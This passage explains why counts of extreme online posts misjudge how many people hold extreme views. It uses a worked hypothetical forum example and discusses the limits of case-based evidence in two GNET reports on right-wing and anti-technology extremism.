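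Extreme posts are an even worse guide to numbers, because a few people write so many of them. In GNET's *Understanding Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremist Activity Online* (2026), Ryan Scrivens reviews studies of jihadist, far-right and incel communities that repeatedly found a small group of very active users. (GNET is the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, an academic research network.)

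In a hypothetical forum, ten people each write 100 extreme posts a month and another 100 people each write one, for a total of 1,100. If the ten most active people write 50 per cent more, the total rises by 45 per cent with no increase in the number of extreme posters. If another 100 people start writing one extreme post each, the number of extreme posters nearly doubles, but the total rises by only 9 per cent. Researchers who want to know how many people hold extreme views should therefore count authors as well as posts, although one author may have several accounts.

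In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams argues from selected cases that online anti-technology content may draw people towards violence. Such cases can show what the arguments are and how existing extremist movements adapt them, but because they were chosen as examples, they can't show how common the arguments are. To estimate that, a researcher would need a random sample of a platform's posts or users. To judge whether the arguments are spreading, they would also need the same kind of sample from an earlier year.

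Even then, the result would describe the platform's users rather than the country. Abrams also cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. That study is closer to evidence about a population, though it doesn't show that the fear came before the support for violence.
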